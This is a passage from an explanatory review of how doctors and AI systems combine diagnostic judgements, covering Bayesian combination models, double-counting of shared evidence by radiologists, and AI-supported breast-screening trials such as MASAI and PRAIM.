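The doctor's odds are 4, the AI's are 2.33 and the starting odds are 1. The combined odds are therefore 9.3, which is a probability of about 90%.

The difference is greatest for rare diseases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one flag is available, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1%. If the AI merely repeats the doctor's reasoning, the chance is still 6.5%.

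A good combination rule must therefore estimate how closely the two parties' judgements are related. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that does this. They had 145 people sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category. The model works as follows:

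1. It uses photographs with known answers to learn how strongly each party's confidence points to the right category, and how closely the two parties' confidence is correlated.
2. It treats a person's rating as a rough sign of a hidden probability, so that "high" can be compared with the classifier's 0.9.
3. For a new photograph, it calculates the probability of each category from both answers and picks the likeliest.

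| What the combination uses | Least distorted photographs | Most distorted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and the person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and the classifier's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Answers and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these, with a correction for typical mistakes in each category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

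Asking people how sure they are takes little effort, and on the most distorted photographs it improved a combination that had used only the answers by five points. The improvement was smaller when the classifier's confidence was already available.

The estimated correlation was about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. An algorithm could therefore be a more useful partner than another person, even if it was somewhat less accurate. But if either the person or the classifier was much better than the other, the mixed pair did worse than two people or two classifiers. The high correlation between people is also a reason for caution about displacement, because its formula assumes that two doctors make independent errors.

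The method can't help much if the AI's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Even a well-calibrated AI can have this weakness, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* points out.

A hospital also needs enough cases with known answers to estimate the correlation, and the estimates could become outdated when the hospital changes its AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore examines when a combination is guaranteed to help across a range of plausible estimates. A doctor who knows that the formula gives human judgement little weight could also exaggerate to get the result they prefer.

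### Counting the same evidence twice

When doctors see the AI's advice, they have to combine it with their own judgement without a formula. Suppose half of the patients in a clinic have pneumonia. A patient's X-ray shows a shadow four times as common in people with pneumonia as in others, but the patient's history is six times as common in people without it. The odds of pneumonia are 4 to 6, a 40% chance, so the doctor correctly leans towards no.

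An AI that sees only the X-ray then reports an 80% chance, which is correct for that image. The report gives the doctor no new information, so the right estimate is still 40%. A doctor who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and wrongly arrives at 73%, even though the report was accurate.

Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*. They define *information overlap*, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, the person estimates a number, and the error is the average squared distance from the truth. Let *p* be the strength of what everyone knows at the start, *q* the strength of the person's evidence and *s* the strength of the AI's. Strength here means precision: the more precise the evidence, the smaller the error. With *T* = *p* + *q* + *s*, a person who ignores the overlap has an error of

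1 ÷ *T* + 2 × λ × *s* ÷ *T*².

The first term would be the whole error if the evidence were independent. The second is the error that overlap adds. Without AI, the person's error is 1 ÷ (*p* + *q*), and the AI's error is 1 ÷ (*p* + *s*).

If *p* and *q* are both 1 and 60% of the AI's evidence is already familiar to the person, the errors are:

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
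|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 1.6 | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.385 |

The person does slightly worse with the weak AI, because it mostly repeats evidence the person already has. With the AI of equal strength, the two together do better than either alone. The strongest AI does better alone than with the person.

In this model, advice always helps when the overlap is below 50%. Above that, it helps only if the AI is strong enough, and when the overlap is very high (above 75% in this example), the team can never beat both of its members. A perfectly rational person would never do worse with the AI, whatever the overlap. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap directly.

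The model also implies that, if people never learn to allow for overlap, a sufficiently strong AI will do better alone. But this assumes that people know exactly how reliable they and the AI are and make only this one mistake.

### Evidence from 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists for this mistake. They assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had only the X-ray. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers, so accuracy here means agreement with that panel.

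The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history helped, reducing their average distance from the panel's answer by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the AI's probabilities.

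The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were already confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared several models of how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the two as independent and gave the AI's evidence too little weight, 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would remove the overlap between the two and give each a weight of 1.

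In the pneumonia example, these weights would reduce the AI's evidence from 4 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, and the doctor would reach about 50%. That is closer to the correct 40% than the 73% a doctor would reach by giving the AI full weight. Distrusting the AI can therefore partly protect people who count evidence twice, so training that only encouraged radiologists to trust the AI more could make some of their decisions worse.

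Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still moves closer to the truth. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's evidence as independent would move a radiologist in the wrong direction. In those cases, the advice moved radiologists' assessments further from the panel's answer, by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the double-counting explanation, but the researchers inferred it from a statistical model and did not plan that part of the analysis in advance. The AI was also an academic system first described in 2019, so radiologists may weight a newer one's advice differently.

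Displacement prevents radiologists from making either mistake, because they never see the AI's probability. But a majority vote counts shared evidence more than once. If the same shadow misleads both the first radiologist and the AI, their agreement settles the case, even if the patient's history would have led another radiologist to a different answer.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should decide each case, given the AI's probability. If a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, the best policy involves a radiologist in 51% of cases and, in most of those, doesn't show the radiologist the AI's advice. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, the best policy would show them the advice much more often.

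According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has proposed a slightly different form of selective automation, in which clinicians would see the AI's advice on their share of the cases only when they were unsure. But the AI would already have handled the cases it was confident about, so clinicians would see only its uncertain advice, which did harm on average. The published results report the effects of the AI's uncertainty and the radiologist's uncertainty separately, so they do not show whether advice helps when both are unsure.

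## AI triage and double reading in breast screening

Cabitza and colleagues could only simulate a protocol in which a second doctor settles disagreements between a doctor and an AI. European breast-screening programmes already have two readers and a way to settle disagreements between them. Clinics in Sweden and Germany have added AI to this system and used it in screening hundreds of thousands of women.

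### Ordinary double reading

In a typical programme, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In Germany, if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some other programmes have a third radiologist settle disagreements.

A second reader catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose each radiologist spots 75% of the visible cancers and wrongly flags 4% of healthy women. If their errors are independent, at least one of them flags 94% of the cancers, but also 8% of the healthy women. The conference has to clear most of those healthy women without also clearing women who have cancer. In the German study described below, 118 of every 1,000 scans went to a conference, 42 women had to come back for tests, and six had cancer.

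Because cancer is so rare in screening, a radiologist who never recalled anyone would be right more than 99% of the time. Programmes therefore use other measures:

- The *detection rate* is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.
- The *recall rate* is the share of women who have to return for tests.
- *Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round.

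Not every interval cancer results from a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31% of cases.

### MASAI: a risk score sets the number of readers

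The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used a commercial system called Transpara:

1. The AI gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads scans that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. Readers see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marks suspicious areas, but readers turn these marks on only after looking at the images themselves.
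4. Readers clear the woman, recall her, or refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. If the score is above 9.8, their instructions are to recall her unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

The AI never clears a woman by itself. It only decides whether her scan needs a second reader.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report results for women screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial randomised 105,934 women. The interval cancer data in the table come from a later paper.

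| | AI protocol | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The cancer detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% interval 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The AI group had 83 more recalls than the group screened without AI, made up of 76 more cancers and seven more false alarms.

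Radiologists kept false alarms low partly by overruling the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Recalling the whole group would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 they made.

Showing the score first encourages anchoring, which the researchers intended. They wanted radiologists to be more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall those with low scores. This makes sense if cancer is much more common at high scores, but the AI derives its score from the same image the radiologist reads, so the radiologist could still count the same shadow twice, once through the score and once through their own reading.

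### What randomisation settles

A computer assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so neither she nor the staff who took it could influence the assignment. The two groups had almost identical ages and medical histories. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so those who favored AI could not choose to read only with it. The difference in detection is therefore very unlikely to come from differences between the women or their readers.

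Randomisation can't separate the effects of the triage, the visible scores and the marks, because the trial tested them together. Removing a second reader should, if anything, lower detection, so the scores, the marks or the time saved must have more than made up for that. Radiologists also knew which group they were reading, and may have looked harder when they knew the AI would check them. The trial involved 16 radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

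*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate, the trial's main outcome, was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, but it did not establish a reduction. There were fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the paper presents these counts only descriptively.

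Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% (p = .031). Most of that rise came from screening finding more cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78.4%. Higher sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that women avoided a later diagnosis.

### PRAIM: a normal label, silence or an alert

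The German study, PRAIM, kept two readers for every scan and used a different AI system, Vara:

1. The AI labels a scan "normal" if it is confident that there is no cancer. It did so for 57% of scans.
2. It gives no opinion on scans it is unsure about, a form of the abstention described earlier.
3. If a scan looks highly suspicious to the AI, it stays silent until a radiologist calls the scan normal. A *safety-net* alert then marks the suspicious area and asks the radiologist to reconsider.
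4. The radiologist accepts or rejects the alert, and the usual conference follows if either reader has flagged the scan.

Radiologists see the alert after making their own judgement, but they can see the normal label in the worklist before they open the scan. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the label may lower recalls by making radiologists less inclined to question it.

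The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI software. For 59% of that group, only one reader did.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
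| Recalls per 1,000, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal, 30 on unlabelled ones and 99 on those in the safety net. The software could not time readings without AI, and scans without cancer are probably quicker to read anyway, so the time saved is unknown.

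The researchers also calculated that if the AI had cleared every normal-labelled scan without a radiologist, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans had the normal label, and 20 of them had cancer. Clearing these scans automatically would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm but missed 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 normal-labelled scans.

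### When radiologists choose which scans to read with AI

Radiologists in PRAIM chose which software to use for each scan, and that choice determined the scan's group. They could already see which scans were labelled normal when they chose. Some read the scans labelled normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better zoom and made conferences easier. Scans labelled normal therefore made up 59.4% of the AI group and 53.3% of the other group.

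This would distort the comparison even if AI had no effect. Assume that, with or without AI, radiologists find no cancers on normal-labelled scans and 14 per 1,000 on all others. Given those shares, the detection rate would be 5.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.5 in the other group, so AI would appear to lower detection by 13%.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model that used the AI's label and the set of radiologists involved to estimate how likely each scan was to be read with AI. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and little weight to scans from radiologists who almost always or almost never used it.

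The correction raised the estimated gain in detection from 8% to 17.6% and changed the estimated effect on recalls from a 16% increase to a 2.5% decrease. Both main results therefore depend heavily on the correction, which can only adjust for differences that the model includes. Two unlabelled scans may look very different, and a radiologist might have switched programs because one looked difficult. A check for remaining bias estimated it at 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a fairly large bias could remain. MASAI avoided this problem by randomising whether AI was used.

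### What the safety net caught

| Step in the AI group | Scans | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of all scans |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The woman had to return for tests | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. An alert appeared for only one woman in 117, which should limit the kind of alert fatigue seen with hospital drug warnings.

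According to the paper, radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This probably overstates the alerts' effect, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have flagged some of the cancers anyway. Even if all 204 were found only because of the alerts, they account for 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, slightly less than the estimated gain of 1.0.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. The study could not measure how many rejections were mistakes, because women who are not recalled do not have biopsies. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for cancers that appear in these women over the following two to three years.

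### Telling the second reader that an AI read first

A second reader may treat an opinion differently if it comes from an AI. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious areas, and all marks looked the same on screen. One of four other radiologists then saw the marks and made the final decision. The researchers randomised whether the AI or a radiologist read first and, separately, whether to tell the second reader which it was.

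| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, so false alarms lower it. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, and second readers removed only some of them, so final accuracy was lower when the AI read first. The paper's abstract presents the final figures for AI-first readings as if they were the AI's own.

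The researchers then compared correct first opinions from the AI with correct ones from humans, and did the same for wrong opinions. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14, interval 1.45 to 3.15). They conclude that second readers overturned wrong AI opinions more readily than wrong human ones.

Suspicion of AI is one possible reason, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had marked. The reader knew the marks were the AI's in seven of those 13 cases and didn't know in the other six, so the label probably didn't cause the dismissals.

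Disclosing who had read first seemed to help second readers correct errors. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they did not (p = .029). The abstract presents this as the effect of revealing that the first reader was an AI, but the figures appear to include readings in which the first reader was a person. They support telling readers where an opinion came from, but they don't show that the word "AI" in particular makes readers more careful.

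These radiologists had no earlier mammograms to compare, and more than a third of the women had cancer. Reweighted to a realistic cancer rate, the results imply 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the AI first and 168 with a radiologist first. These rates are roughly ten times those in MASAI's groups with and without AI, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute numbers.

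### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis

Some cancers that screening finds would never have caused symptoms. Detecting them is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to surgery that does not benefit the woman. Much of the concern is about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and may never do so.

In MASAI, 23 of the 76 extra cancers detected were in situ. Low-grade DCIS, the least dangerous kind, did not increase (three cases in each group), while high-grade DCIS rose from 20 to 32. This is reassuring, though the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. PRAIM's results are more worrying because DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounted for more than half of the total increase, and the rise in invasive cancers from 4.8 to 5.2 could be due to chance.

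Later screening rounds can help show whether the extra cancers are early finds or overdiagnosis. So far, MASAI's AI group has had 76 more cancers at screening and 11 fewer between rounds, or 65 more in total. If these were dangerous cancers found early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next rounds, because those cancers are no longer there to find. A lasting excess would point to overdiagnosis or to a chance difference between the groups.

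### When the readers and the AI change

A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would read about 2,800 if MASAI's 44% reduction applied evenly. With less practice, radiologists might become worse at reading scans without AI. Programmes need that skill when the software fails, as it did on 342 scans in MASAI.

The trial allows a crude check for fading skill, because the same radiologists read for both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives cancer detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without for the first 80,033 women. Subtracting those cancers from the final totals leaves rates of about 7.2 and 4.5 for the last 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI better, which would explain the rise in the AI group. The fall in the other group could reflect fading skill, but it amounts to only about eight cancers and could easily be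 chance. The trial also recruited for just 20 months, which is too short to judge the effect of a career spent with AI.

Testing readers regularly without AI would be more informative. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Status Mammografiprogrammet* (2025) lists PERFORMS, a scheme that tests readers on sets of mammograms, among the programme's plans for 2026.

The AI also changes over time. During PRAIM, Vara's software had ten updates, three of which replaced the AI models, so the results come from a series of systems. The same threshold can also select a different share of scans in different places. Transpara's designers calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% of the scans in MASAI scored 10. A programme that copied the threshold without checking it could end up with far more or far fewer double readings than it planned.

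### Where programmes have adopted AI

Denmark's Capital Region began using a similar form of triage in November 2021, before MASAI had reported any results. One radiologist reads low-risk scans, and two read the rest with AI assistance. At first, "low-risk" meant a Transpara score of up to 5, and the region raised the limit to 7 in May 2022, according to *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Lillholm, Lynge and colleagues, 2024).

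*Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) reports that readings fell by a third and cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. The recall rate was 2.72% under the first threshold and 2.29% under the second. This is a before-and-after comparison, and women in the AI period seem to have gone longer since their last mammogram, which would give cancers more time to grow.

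The single radiologist reading each low-risk scan still caught cancers that mattered, 14 among 53,438 scans. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologists could see and the AI could not. The region has since moved from the Transpara version that MASAI tested to a newer one.

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says in NE Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors?* that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Norway is running its own randomised trial first. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway* describes a protocol in which one radiologist reads scans that score up to 7, two read those that score 8 to 10, and any scan above 9.8 goes to a consensus meeting whatever the readers think. Readers therefore can't dismiss the riskiest scans without that meeting, though they could in MASAI. According to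 BiotechHunter, the trial started in November 2024, with a planned enrolment of 150,000 women.

England will test a different protocol in its EDITH trial, with AI standing in for the second reader at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The trial will include nearly 700,000 women and cost £10 million over three years (CNA, 2026, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*). New Zealand's government announced in May 2026 that it would procure and validate an AI for the same role (Sowerby, 2026, *A second set of eyes for BreastScreen Aotearoa*).

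Replacing one of two readers with AI halves the initial readings radiologists do but moves some of the work to arbitration. Sossavi and colleagues cite a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists but increased arbitration by 38%. They also cite later evidence from the same study that radiologists in consensus discussions gave less weight to the AI's flags than to a colleague's.
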